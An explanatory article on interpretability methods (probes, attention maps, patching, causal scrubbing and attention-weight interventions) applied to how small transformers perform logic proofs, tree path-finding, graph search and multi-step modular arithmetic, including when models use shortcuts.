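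The method worked well on one problem, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first estimates 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits. It then converts the number to 419,430 in decimal and gets 19. It eventually attributes the difference to a leading zero, which doesn't count. Blocking attention revealed a link from the sentence proposing to recheck the 20 to the one stating the conflict, and another from the decimal value to the sentences that verify it. A person would draw these links too, but they come from one example, and the researchers interpreted them after seeing the results.

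An attention map of a written logic proof can look even more like reasoning. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examined the last layer of Qwen3-8B as it solved a ProofWriter puzzle. After the model wrote "Gary is round", many later tokens attended to this conclusion in one head. In another head, attention moved along the conclusion word by word as the model copied it into its list of known facts.

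The researchers then strengthened the attention from each rule's label to the text of that rule and blocked attention to the other rules. Accuracy on 600 ProofWriter questions rose from 79.7% to 82.5% for Qwen3-32B but stayed at 76.3% for Phi-4. These results don't confirm what the heads do during a proof, because the change applied only while the model was reading the prompt. Qwen3-32B also improved when they adjusted all heads instead of selecting heads by their patterns.

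### One step of a proof, seen three ways

The last step of the Fiona proof uses "green" and "red" to conclude "nice". If a model writes the whole proof out, each method can examine that step:

| Method | Evidence for the step | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on hidden states | "green", "red" and "nice" appear in the right order, with "red" next to "nice" | later statements are more surprising |
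| Attention map | the tokens of "nice" give large weights to "green" and "red" | repeated words, or copying into a list |
| Patched heads | replacing "green" changes which rule the model chooses, and a few heads carry the change | the same heads carry any word the model needs from the context |

The edge from "green" to "nice" is a good test because it skips three levels. Most edges join neighbouring levels, so the probes can place both statements correctly and still miss this one. A large attention weight would suggest the edge but could have other causes. A researcher can use patching to test the edge directly, changing only "Fiona is green" to "Fiona is kind" in the written proof. The rule that requires green and red then no longer applies, so a model that uses this edge should not write "Fiona is nice" based on that rule.

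A model that still does so may have got "green" from elsewhere, for example by deriving it again from "Fiona is cold", so the researcher would have to change that fact as well. Patching can test edges one at a time, but the researcher has to propose each edge first, and can use probes or attention maps to find candidates with little computation.

All three methods require the intermediate statements to appear in the text. When a model answers in a single forward pass, "Fiona is red" has no tokens of its own, so there is no sentence to attend to and no obvious position to patch. A researcher first has to find where in the residual stream the model stores that conclusion, if it forms it at all.

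## Finding a path in a tree: one level per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues studied a small transformer that finds paths in trees, and located the steps it computes without writing them out. They inferred its procedure from the attention maps, then tested that interpretation by intervening on the model.

### The task

Each puzzle is a tree of 16 nodes in which every node has at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges as pairs of tokens, parent first, then gives a goal (one of the leaves) and the root. The model has to write the path from the root down to the goal. Here is a smaller puzzle of the same kind:

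```
         A
       /   \
      B     C
      |    / \
      D   E   F
          |
          G
```

The prompt could be "C F, A B, E G, B D, A C, C E", followed by the goal G and the root A. The answer is C, E, G. The first step is the hardest, because the edges from A to B and from A to C look alike. The model has to work out which branch contains G before it writes anything.

The transformer has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. It was trained on 150,000 trees with their edges listed in random order, then wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. There are more than 10¹⁷ such trees, so it can't have memorised them all.

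The model could still have used a shortcut. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, found one in the published training data, where the nodes have numbers instead of letters. Whenever a parent was off the path to the goal, its child had a higher number, so an edge from 12 to 3 would reveal that node 12 was on the path. After they removed this pattern and retrained the model, it got 99.9% of whole paths right, and they report that it works as Brinkmann and colleagues described.

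### Climbing from the goal

Going up a tree is easier than going down, since a node can have two children but only one parent. The model starts at the goal and climbs towards the root, a procedure known as backward chaining. In the small puzzle, the climb takes place at the last token, A:

1. Layer 1 joins the two ends of each edge. In the pair "E G", it copies the label E to the position of G, which now holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal, G, to the last token.
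2. In layer 2, the head at the last token finds the edge whose child is G and copies the parent, E.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge whose child is E and copies C.
4. In layer 4, the head finds the edge whose child is C. Its parent is A, where the path has to start, so the next node is C.

The model writes C, then climbs from G again to find E.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree deduction heads. A deduction head finds an earlier occurrence of a label and copies the token before it. Many language models have induction heads, which copy the token after the label instead. A deduction head depends on layer 1 because a head copies information from the same position that it matches, so that position must hold both the child's label for the match and the parent's label for the copy.

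Linear probes on the residual stream support this account of layer 1:

| What the probe predicts | Where it reads | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the edge | child's token | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| the edge | parent's token | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| the goal | current node on the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The score at the parent's token stays low because the child comes later in the sequence, and the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. Only layer 1 lies between the two measurements, so it must have moved the information to the other two positions.

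For layer 2, Brinkmann and colleagues also confirmed the matching rule from the weights. In later layers, the feed-forward blocks make that calculation too complicated, so the researchers used causal scrubbing instead.

### Testing the climb with causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced this method, which swaps internal quantities that should mean the same thing if the hypothesis is right.

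The hypothesis here is that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node that is $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. In the small puzzle, the head in layer 3 should write C, which is two edges above G. Its output should therefore be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where C is two edges above the goal, even if the rest of the tree is different. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

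$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $L$ on the right is a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers. $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. The vocabulary has 35 tokens, so this is ln 35 ≈ 3.56. If the normal loss were 0.05 and a swap raised it to 0.40, the recovered share would be (0.40 − 3.56) / (0.05 − 3.56) = 0.90.

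For paths of up to five edges, one fewer than the number of layers, the swaps preserved close to 100% of the model's performance. On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the first four heads do, but it failed for the heads in layers 5 and 6, where swapping the outputs made the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

Nearly 100% is a very good result. Redwood Research's hypotheses about a model that checks brackets recovered 72% to 88%. Redwood's first hypothesis about induction heads recovered 35%, and a more detailed one recovered 86%. But those tests were harder to pass because they made many swaps at once, with up to 51 different inputs in a single run, while Brinkmann and colleagues tested each head's output separately.

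Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong hypothesis. A hypothesis about a head that contributes nothing would get a perfect score, because swapping the head's output would change nothing. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses another case, where two hypotheses describe different internal steps but give the same overall result. If one hypothesis is that a component stores a positive number $x$ and another is that it stores $1/x$, both allow the same swaps, so the test can't distinguish them.

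In the published attention maps, the heads attend to the edges that the hypothesis predicts, which makes an idle head less likely. A more direct test would change the node instead of preserving it. In the small puzzle, a researcher could replace the output of layer 3 with its output on a tree where B is two edges above the goal. If the climb determines the answer, the model should write B instead of C.

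### Partial paths at register tokens

A climb from the goal covers at most five edges, but a path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15. For longer paths, the model also climbs at other positions in the prompt, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These are tokens the model doesn't otherwise need, such as commas and tokens whose information it has already copied elsewhere.

Suppose the path is P → Q → R → S → T → U → V, with V as the goal. By the end of layer 4, the last token has climbed three edges, from V to S. In the same layers, a register token that started at S can climb to P. The two partial paths share S, so the last two layers can join them and identify Q as the first step. Neither Brinkmann and colleagues nor Maltoni and Ferrara worked out exactly how the heads join the paths.

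The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so they start climbing without information about it. Each one tends to start from the same node in every tree. For example, the token at position 36 usually starts from node 6, but it starts from another node if 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the prompt. Many of the partial paths are therefore probably irrelevant to the puzzle.

At these positions, nearly all of a head's attention goes to a single token, so Brinkmann and colleagues could read each partial path from the attention maps. They then trained a probe to recover the same paths from the residual stream after layer 4. It reached an F1 score of 92.82%, so the stream contains most of the path information they had read from the maps.

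To test whether the model uses these paths, they replaced the stream at the register tokens with its value from another tree. They did this only at forks, where the model has to choose between children. The replacement had no effect on the predictions when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five edges, and a clear effect beyond that. We would expect this if the model needs the partial paths only when the main climb is too short.

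### Looking one step ahead

The heads in layers 5 and 6 also apply a simpler rule, which helps when the climbs don't determine the answer. They attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to raises its parent's score and lowers its child's. Nodes already on the written path also get lower scores.

Suppose D is missing from the small puzzle, so that B is a leaf. At A, the heads attend to the edges C → E, C → F and E → G. If every change has size 1, the scores are:

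| Node | A | B | C | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a parent | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| As a child | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Already on the path | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

C has the highest score, which is the right answer for the goal G. But the calculation doesn't use the goal, so C would score highest even if the goal were B. Putting D back in the tree raises B's score to +1, but C still scores highest with +2, even if the goal is D. The rule works best in trees with long paths, because these leave few nodes for side branches and a wrong turn often leads straight to a leaf.

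Probes for the current node's children had an F1 score of 0 after layer 4, 48% after layer 5 and 98% after layer 6. This is further evidence that the last two heads do this work.

Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the causal scrubbing, but did not change what the last two heads read from the edges and the register tokens. This recovered most of the performance across all path lengths, so these heads need little from the rest of the prompt. But the result is weak evidence for the lookahead rule, because the test left everything the rule uses unchanged.

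### Recovering the path from attention

For short paths, the last token's attention is enough to recover the solution. The last token attends to one edge of the path in each layer, starting with the edge nearest the goal. A researcher who expected a search down from the root would find the right edges in the opposite order.

For long paths, a probe limited to the last token, like the one used on GPT-2, would miss the edges that only the register tokens read. Probing all positions would capture those edges, but also partial paths unrelated to the answer. A researcher would have to patch the register tokens one by one to learn which partial paths the model uses.

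In the last two layers, when the model looks one step ahead, its attention puts little weight on the edges leaving the current node, one of which is the correct next step. A method that keeps only the largest weights would discard that edge. A trained probe could learn to identify these edges by their low weights, but this would not show that the model had found a path to the goal.

The 99.7% accuracy also combines answers from the climb with educated guesses. Scores for recovered trees should therefore be reported separately for each distance to the goal, because a good average could come mostly from short paths.

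The model was trained on shuffled edge lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed it only on prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, which further limits these conclusions. They saw similar mechanisms with other orders, sometimes at different register tokens, but did not study them in detail.

### When the model can write the climb down

The model needs its layers to climb the tree because its answer has to start at the root. When Maltoni and Ferrara gave the same task to a transformer with two layers and no feed-forward blocks, it got only 54% of the paths right. When it wrote the path from the goal to the root instead, accuracy rose to 99.7% after two passes through the training data. Each node it writes becomes the starting point for the next step, so each forward pass has to climb only one edge.

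Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that even one layer can learn this. With one head, the model can write the path from the goal to the root. With two, it can then write the path in reverse, from the root to the goal. One head finds the next node, while the other tracks whether the model is climbing or descending and switches the direction at the root.

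The proof also shows that gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches these solutions when the weights start at zero. The solutions also work on trees of other shapes, but the training trees must be perfectly balanced, and the vectors for different nodes must be at right angles to each other. The input also represents each edge as one vector containing both labels, so the model doesn't have to join them first, as layer 1 did in Brinkmann and colleagues' model. In a model like this, the attention maps show one edge of the path per written token instead of one per layer.

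Training on whole paths also helps a model learn to climb internally. The last nodes of a path are close to the goal and easy to predict, and Maltoni and Ferrara found that their six-layer model learned them first. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed this help by asking only for the first node after the root on the path to the goal. They used star-shaped trees, in which several branches of equal length leave the root, so looking for leaves one step ahead does not help. They also trained each model on branches of a single length.

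A small eight-layer transformer solved most of these puzzles when the branches were three nodes long but failed at four, so its limit was well below its number of layers. GPT-5.4 solved puzzles with branches of up to seven nodes when its prompt included solved examples. Models that learned to write out the climb from the goal could handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

Xu and colleagues also measured the share of the small model's attention to edges that went to the correct branch. With $k$ branches, the share was close to $1/k$ whenever the model failed. When it succeeded with three or more branches, the share was much higher, which suggests that it was climbing from the goal. But with two branches, the share stayed near one half even when the model solved the puzzles. Xu and colleagues suggest that in this case the model follows one branch from the root and chooses the other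 if it doesn't reach the goal, so evenly divided attention doesn't show that a model is guessing.

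## Searching a graph: rebuilding the computation by changing attention weights

At the register tokens, Brinkmann and colleagues could read each partial path from the attention maps, because nearly all of a head's attention went to one token. When a head spreads its attention more widely, as many do, the largest weight may not be the one that matters. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) select weights by their effect rather than their size. They change each weight, measure what happens, and build a diagram of the computation from the weights that made a difference.

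### The task

Each puzzle is a directed acyclic graph, like the proof about Fiona. The prompt lists the edges in random order and ends with a start node and a goal. The model has to give the next node on a path from the start to the goal. One example has the edges 4 → 1, 8 → 3, 3 → 6, 8 → 4 and 2 → 3, with 8 as the start and 6 as the goal, so the answer is 3. If every edge is a rule such as "If Alice has fur, then Alice sheds", the same puzzle is a search for a proof.

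A tree has only one path up from the goal. In this graph, node 3 has two parents, 8 and 2, so a model that climbs from node 6 has to keep track of both.

Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of a puzzle by its lookahead:

$$L = \min\big(|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\big)$$

$|P|$ is the length of the path to the goal, and the $S_i$ are the other paths from the start that share no other nodes with $P$. In the example, the paths through 3 and 4 both have two edges, so the lookahead is 2. The formula takes the minimum because a model can also find the answer by elimination, so a long path to the goal doesn't make a puzzle hard if the other paths are all short.

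### Training data that blocks shortcuts

Random graphs rarely require much search. In 10 million of them, the lookahead was usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. Saparov and colleagues therefore wrote a second generator, which produces what they call the balanced distribution. Their appendix describes how it builds a graph with a chosen lookahead $L$:

1. It makes a chain of $L$ edges from the start to the goal.
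2. It attaches other chains of length $L$ or $L + 1$ to the start, so the right branch doesn't stand out by its length.
3. It adds a chain that leads into the start. Otherwise the start would be the only node without a parent.
4. It adds more nodes with up to three parents and three children each, and prefers to link them to nodes that already have many links. This makes the number of links a poor guide to the path.
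5. It shuffles the node numbers, which blocks the kind of shortcut that Maltoni and Ferrara found in the tree puzzles.

Asking for only one node also helps. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studied star-shaped graphs on which a model has to write out the whole branch that ends at the goal. Decoder-only models did no better than picking a branch at random, because they learned a shortcut that used up the training signal. Every node after the first can be found by following a single edge from the previous one, so a model can get most of the branch right in training without learning to choose it.

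The main model has the architecture of GPT-2 but only six layers, with one head each. It has no causal mask and takes prompts of up to 128 tokens. After training on 883 million balanced examples, it was at least 96% accurate at every lookahead from 1 to 20. It handled much longer lookaheads than the eight-layer transformer of Xu and colleagues, possibly because they trained each model on branches of a single length, without easier puzzles to start from.

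### Merging paths

Saparov and colleagues suspected that the model searches from all nodes at once. Each node's position stores a set of nodes that it can reach, and each layer merges these sets. On the chain A → B → C → D → E, the sets would grow like this:

| After layer | Stored at A | Stored at B | Stored at C | Stored at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | B, C | C, D | D, E |
| 2 | A, B, C | B, C, D | C, D, E | D, E |
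| 3 | A, B, C, D, E | B, C, D, E | C, D, E | D, E |

In layer 2, the position of A reads from B, the furthest node in its set, and adds B's set to its own. In layer 3, it reads from C, whose set also grew in layer 2. A's reach grows from one edge to two and then four, and a fourth layer could extend it to eight. Backward chaining, which climbs one edge per layer, would need five layers to cover this chain, including the first layer, which joins the edges.

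The model could equally store the nodes that lead to each node. Either way, it has to pick an answer from the stored sets. In the puzzle with start 8 and goal 6, the set at node 3 contains 6 but the set at node 4 doesn't, so the next node is 3.

### Rebuilding the computation in five steps

The researchers test for path merging by analysing one input at a time. A link below means that one position reads from another in a particular layer.

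1. They run the model and record its attention weights and the score of its answer before the softmax.
2. In the last layer, they take the weights that the last token gives. They set each one to zero and recompute the score. Then they set it to the largest weight in the row instead, rescale the row to add up to 1, and recompute the score again. A link is important if either change lowers the score by more than $\alpha = 0.4$. If no link passes, they keep those with the largest effect.
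3. They make the same two changes to every weight in the earlier layers. A link is important if a change lowers the answer's score by more than 0.4. It is also important if it shifts the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than $\sqrt{d}/20$, where $d$ is the model dimension.
4. For each important link, they look for the parts of the input that cause it. They replace a node number with an unused one, or blank out the position of one token, while keeping the earlier attention weights frozen. If the new query and the old key then give a dot product that differs by more than $\sqrt{d}/10$ in the expected direction, the reading position holds that piece of information and the head uses it. Swapping the roles of query and key tests the position it reads from.
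5. They assemble the links from the bottom up. At first, each position holds only its own token and place in the prompt. A link is explainable if both of its ends already hold the information it depends on, and the reading position then holds all of that information. Finally, they trace the links back from the last token and drop any that do not lead to it.

In the chain example, A reads from C in layer 3. If A's position stores C by then, replacing C in the prompt with an unused letter should change the query at A. Step 4 would detect this change, and step 5 would check that an earlier link could have brought C to A's position.

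A drop of 0.4 in the answer's score cuts its odds against any other token by a third. The other two thresholds are harder to interpret because they depend on the hidden dimension. Saparov and colleagues give this as 16, which would make the thresholds 0.2 and 0.4. But they also give each of the 128 positions its own entry in the input vector, so the stream must be wider than 16 and the thresholds are probably higher.

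Step 5 credits a position with the information the head used for matching, which assumes that the head also copied that information. This assumption can be tested at a later layer if that layer's own match depends on the same information. The last layer's copying can't be tested this way, so the method doesn't establish what the last token finally receives.

### Information from the position with the smallest weight

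Saparov and colleagues also tested attention weights by raising them because, in some layers, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the information came from that one.

For example, suppose a head reads from four positions whose value vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). With weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, its output is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). The zero in the last place identifies the fourth position, and a later layer can recover it by subtracting each entry from 1/3. Setting the fourth weight to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Raising it to 1/3 and rescaling makes all four weights 1/4, so the output no longer distinguishes the fourth position from the others.

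A spanning tree would connect the first three positions and leave out the one that matters, and it could similarly miss the low-weight edges in Brinkmann and colleagues' model. Raising and lowering attention weights can catch such cases even when the researcher doesn't expect them.

### The cost of changing every weight

The researchers calculate that the number of forward passes grows as $Ln^2mF$, where $L$ is now the number of layers, $n$ the length of the input, $m$ the number of inputs and $F$ the number of input features to change. A full-length prompt has 6 × 128² = 98,304 attention weights. With up to 169 features to change (41 node numbers and 128 positions), the formula gives about 17 million forward passes for one input. The actual number is lower because step 4 covers only the important links.

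LLaMA 7B has 1,024 heads, so a prompt of the same length has about 8.5 million weights that the causal mask doesn't already set to zero. Testing each weight once would take 8.5 million runs of a much larger model. The method is therefore limited to small models, which don't always learn the task. When Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on larger and larger graphs, the share that learned to search fell almost to zero at the largest sizes, and making the models bigger did not help.

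### How many inputs path merging explains

The researchers rebuilt the computation for 2,000 new inputs, 100 from the random graphs and 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19. They kept only the links that merge paths and the links that copy from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path to the goal, an unbroken chain of merges led from that node's token in the first layer to the last token in the last layer.

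For the model trained on balanced graphs, this was true of 92% to 99% of inputs, depending on the lookahead. For an untrained model, it was true of 5% of inputs on random graphs and at lookahead 1, and 0% in every other case.

Saparov and colleagues also analysed two models with more limited training, one only on random graphs and the other on balanced graphs with a lookahead of at most 12. The table shows each model's accuracy and the share of inputs explained.

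| Training graphs | Lookahead in test | Accuracy | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| balanced, up to 20 | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| | 17 | 98% | 94% |
| balanced, up to 12 | 1 | 100% | 76% |
| | 12 | 100% | 99% |
| | 17 | 53% | 87% |
| random | 4 | 93% | 97% |
| | 5 | 26% | 88% |
| | 17 | 52% | 55% |

The model trained on random graphs is a more informative baseline than the untrained one. At lookahead 5, it solves only 26% of the puzzles, yet path merging "explains" 88%. So on at least about 62% of the puzzles, the analysis finds the full chain of merges but the model answers incorrectly. The model trained up to lookahead 12 behaves similarly at lookahead 17, where its accuracy is about the same as guessing between two branches.

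These models may merge the right paths and then fail to choose between the branches. They would still meet the criterion, which only requires information about each node on the path to reach the last token. Information about the wrong branches may arrive there too.

The opposite mismatch appears at lookahead 1. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 answers every puzzle correctly, but path merging explains only 76% of its answers. At this lookahead the goal is a child of the start, so the model can find the answer without merging paths.

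### Merges that add less than they could

In the best case, every merge joins the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues call such a merge maximal. In layer 3 of the chain example, A could make a smaller merge by reading from B instead of C. B's set would add only D, so A would reach three edges instead of four.

In the model trained on all lookaheads, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal. The researchers note that the model has more layers than it needs for these graphs, so training doesn't push it to make every merge as large as possible. They also use the smaller merges to explain why the model trained up to lookahead 12 fails on longer searches. But at lookahead 17, 80% of that model's merges were maximal, compared with 84% in the model that solved nearly all of these puzzles. Such a small gap can't explain a 45-point difference in accuracy unless the missed merges fall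 in especially important places.

### A shortcut alongside the merges

The analysis discards links of other types, so the model may also use a second procedure on an input that counts as explained. The criterion is closer to recall than to precision because it requires the expected links but doesn't limit additional ones. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their models may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

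Other path-finding models have learned procedures that do not extend the search layer by layer. According to *Spectral Journey* (2025), its shortest-path model uses distances between learned vectors for the edges, and models that look for any path in a directed acyclic graph use distances between vectors for the nodes.

The same weights can also contain both a correct procedure and a shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide which nodes of an undirected graph are connected. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes.

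To find out why, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer. They proved that if its weights treat all nodes alike, the weights split into two parts. One part combines paths, much as in path merging. The other predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many links, without using the paths. The models they trained came close to treating all nodes alike.

The training graphs determine which part grows. With suitable weights, a simplified transformer of $L$ layers can connect nodes up to $3^L$ edges apart. The reach triples with each layer because two nodes whose stored sets overlap can be twice the current reach apart, and copying the other node's set adds the current reach once more. When most training pairs are within this limit, training strengthens the part that combines paths. Pairs farther apart strengthen the shortcut, because the model can't connect them any other way.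 Removing graphs with such pairs from the training data made both simplified and standard transformers learn the correct procedure.

To test for a shortcut in Saparov and colleagues' model, a researcher could cut all the discarded links at once. If the merges are enough, the answers should stay the same. The researcher could also swap the sets of reachable nodes stored at the positions of 3 and 4 in the puzzle with start 8 and goal 6. If the model chooses by these sets, it should answer 4 instead of 3.

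### What theory adds

Mathematical work published in November 2026 confirms that transformers can double their reach in this way. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a transformer with $k$ layers, for any $k \ge 3$, that can check whether a path of up to

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

edges leads from the current node to the goal. The first layer records the edges, the second collects each node's neighbours, and the last chooses the next node. The $k - 3$ layers in between each double the reach. They also proved their results in the proof-checking language Lean.

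With six layers, the formula gives nine edges. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer model was 97% accurate at lookahead 20, so it can't be running this exact construction. It may begin merging a layer earlier or combine a search from the start with one from the goal.

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi's proof about training covers a simpler case, a two-layer model that writes out a depth-first search one node at a time. They fix the first layer and train only the weights that control attention in the second. Given training examples designed for the purpose, the model learns to search graphs that weren't in its training data. It doesn't need path merging, because each forward pass only has to choose the next move.

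One of the model's two heads moves the search forward, and the other backtracks. The forward head attends to the edges leaving the current node and raises the scores of their endpoints. It also attends to the nodes already in the written search and lowers their scores, so that the model doesn't visit them again. In training, both kinds of attention grew at almost the same rate. Two similar attention weights in this head can therefore have opposite effects on nodes' scores.

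## Multi-step arithmetic: attention that points to a shortcut

When a model's answer position attends directly to one of the last numbers in a problem, the model may have skipped the calculation and copied or guessed. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) found this attention pattern in small transformers that reason in hidden states instead of text. The pattern was part of the correct procedure on short problems. It remained on longer problems, but Liang and Pan could no longer find most of the intermediate results.

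### Six thoughts without words

Liang and Pan used a training method called CODI. The model takes six extra steps before it answers. I will call these steps thoughts only because that is CODI's term for them.

At each step, the model uses the hidden state it has just computed as its next input, without turning it into a word. During training, the same model also learns to write out the intermediate results, and CODI pushes the hidden state just before the answer towards the one the model has after writing those results.

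The task starts from a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and applies one rule repeatedly:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, so the answer is 42. This problem has two hops because it applies the rule twice.

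The main model has three layers with two heads each. On two-hop problems, several heads at the answer position gave a large weight to the last input, the 7 in this example. This is consistent with copying the 7, but also with the correct calculation, whose last step uses both the 7 and the 13. Telling them apart requires checking whether the model also computes the 13.

Liang and Pan examined the model's hidden states with linear probes and with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier hidden state. The logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the six thoughts, and the probes decoded it from them almost perfectly. The last input was barely decodable from the thoughts, but a probe decoded it at the answer position with about 85% accuracy.

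Such readings need to be checked against a control model. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on school maths problems with CODI, which feeds hidden states back into the model. They also trained a control that uses learned tokens in place of those states. Intermediate results could be decoded more often from the control than from the CODI model. Removing the fed-back states lowered the CODI model's accuracy on these problems from 41.8% to 25.6%, but left its accuracy on a graph task at 80.0%.

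### Blocking the links and swapping the result

Liang and Pan ran two interventions on the two-hop model. In the first, they blocked the answer position's attention to the thoughts and to the markers before and after them. Accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%; guessing would give about 2%. They then reopened one position at a time.

In the second, they replaced the hidden state at one position with the state at the same position in a problem that has the same last input but a different intermediate result. One such problem has the inputs 3, 5 and 7, an intermediate result of 16 and an answer of 13. If the model uses the stored intermediate result, this swap should change its answer from 42 to 13.

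| Position | Accuracy when only this position is open | Answers that switch after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| start marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| thought 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| thought 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| thought 3 | 94% | – |
| thought 4 | 80% | – |
| thought 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| thought 6 | 28% | about 0% |
| end marker | 4% | about 0% |

The start marker shows why both tests are useful. The answer position can't get the result directly from the marker, but swapping the result at the marker changes most answers because the new result reaches the answer position through the thoughts. A probe can decode the intermediate result at thought 6, but replacing it there has almost no effect, so successful decoding doesn't show that the model uses the result at that position. Blocking thoughts one at a time would probably have been misleading, since any of the first three is nearly enough by itself.

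The same experiments show that the direct link to the last input carries the 7, which the model combines with the 13 from the thoughts. When only thought 2 is open, the 7 can reach the answer position either directly or through that thought. When Liang and Pan changed the last input and then restored the original hidden states at the thoughts, the model never recovered the original answer, but it always did when they restored the answer position after the second layer.

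### What disappears in longer chains

With three hops, both intermediate results appeared in most of the models. With four to 31 hops, usually only the last intermediate result was decodable, and sometimes the last two. The answer position still attended to the final input, so this attention link looks the same whether the model computes every intermediate result or only the last.

The arithmetic itself makes many early steps unnecessary. Suppose a long problem ends with the inputs 10 and 5, and let $s$ be the result before them. The last two steps give

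$$5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6 \equiv 6 \pmod{50}$$

The answer is 6 whatever $s$ is. When the inputs are random numbers from 1 to 49, the last ten inputs determine the answer in about 60% of long problems.

Any input that shares a factor with the modulus erases some information about the previous result. If the modulus is prime, no input does. Liang and Pan compared several moduli on problems with up to 32 inputs:

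| Modulus | Inputs that erase information | Accuracy, no thoughts | Accuracy, CODI | Accuracy, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 49 | 13% | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 46 | 51% | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 59% | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |
| 48 | 66% | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |

Modulus 46 is hard despite its high share of information-erasing inputs because nearly all of them erase only whether the previous result was odd or even. With prime moduli, even the last intermediate result was no longer decodable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast when they replaced the arithmetic with random lookup tables, some of which merged several states into one.

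The CODI model is wrong more than half the time at modulus 50, so its partial chain does not reliably solve long problems. When an early input was changed, restoring the thoughts recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the thoughts carry information about early inputs that the logit lens and the probes did not detect. Failing to find an intermediate result therefore doesn't prove that the model skipped the step.

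### Fixed and varied premise order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found a clearer failure in models that answer without writing out intermediate steps. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on additions and subtractions mod 23, with one to five steps per problem. They trained one model on premises that always followed the order of the calculation, and another on premises in varied orders.

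The fixed-order model solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had seen neither length in training. The varied-order model solved all two-step problems but only about 40% of five-step problems. Putting the premises back in calculation order barely improved its accuracy.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the second model combines the numbers directly, using the sign in front of each, without working out the variables. Take this problem:

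m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22. What is b?

| | Full chain | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | m = 11, z = 0, b = 22 | 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, which is 21 mod 23 |
| The end of the second premise reads from | 11 and the stored value of m | nothing it needs |
| The answer position reads from | 22 and the stored value of z | 16, 5, 11 and 22 |

If the second premise were z = m − 11, the shortcut would give 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. The shortcut fails only when a premise subtracts a variable, because that reverses the sign of every term in the variable's expression. Like the one-step lookahead rule in the path-finding model, it often gives the right answer without following the full procedure.

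A link from the answer position to 22 doesn't distinguish the two columns because it appears in both. Links to 16 and 5 would be stronger evidence of the shortcut, but a model that follows the full chain might also attend to these numbers without using them. A researcher could test this by blocking those two links at the answer position only. The full chain would still give 22, since the end of the first premise already has information from both numbers, but the shortcut would lose part of its sum.

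### The test with subtracted variables

Lin and colleagues distinguished the models by comparing their accuracy on problems with different numbers of premises that subtract a variable. On five-step problems in calculation order, the varied-order model scored 92% with no such premise, 20% with one, and 4%, about the rate of guessing, with two. The fixed-order model's accuracy hardly changed, even on seven-step problems.

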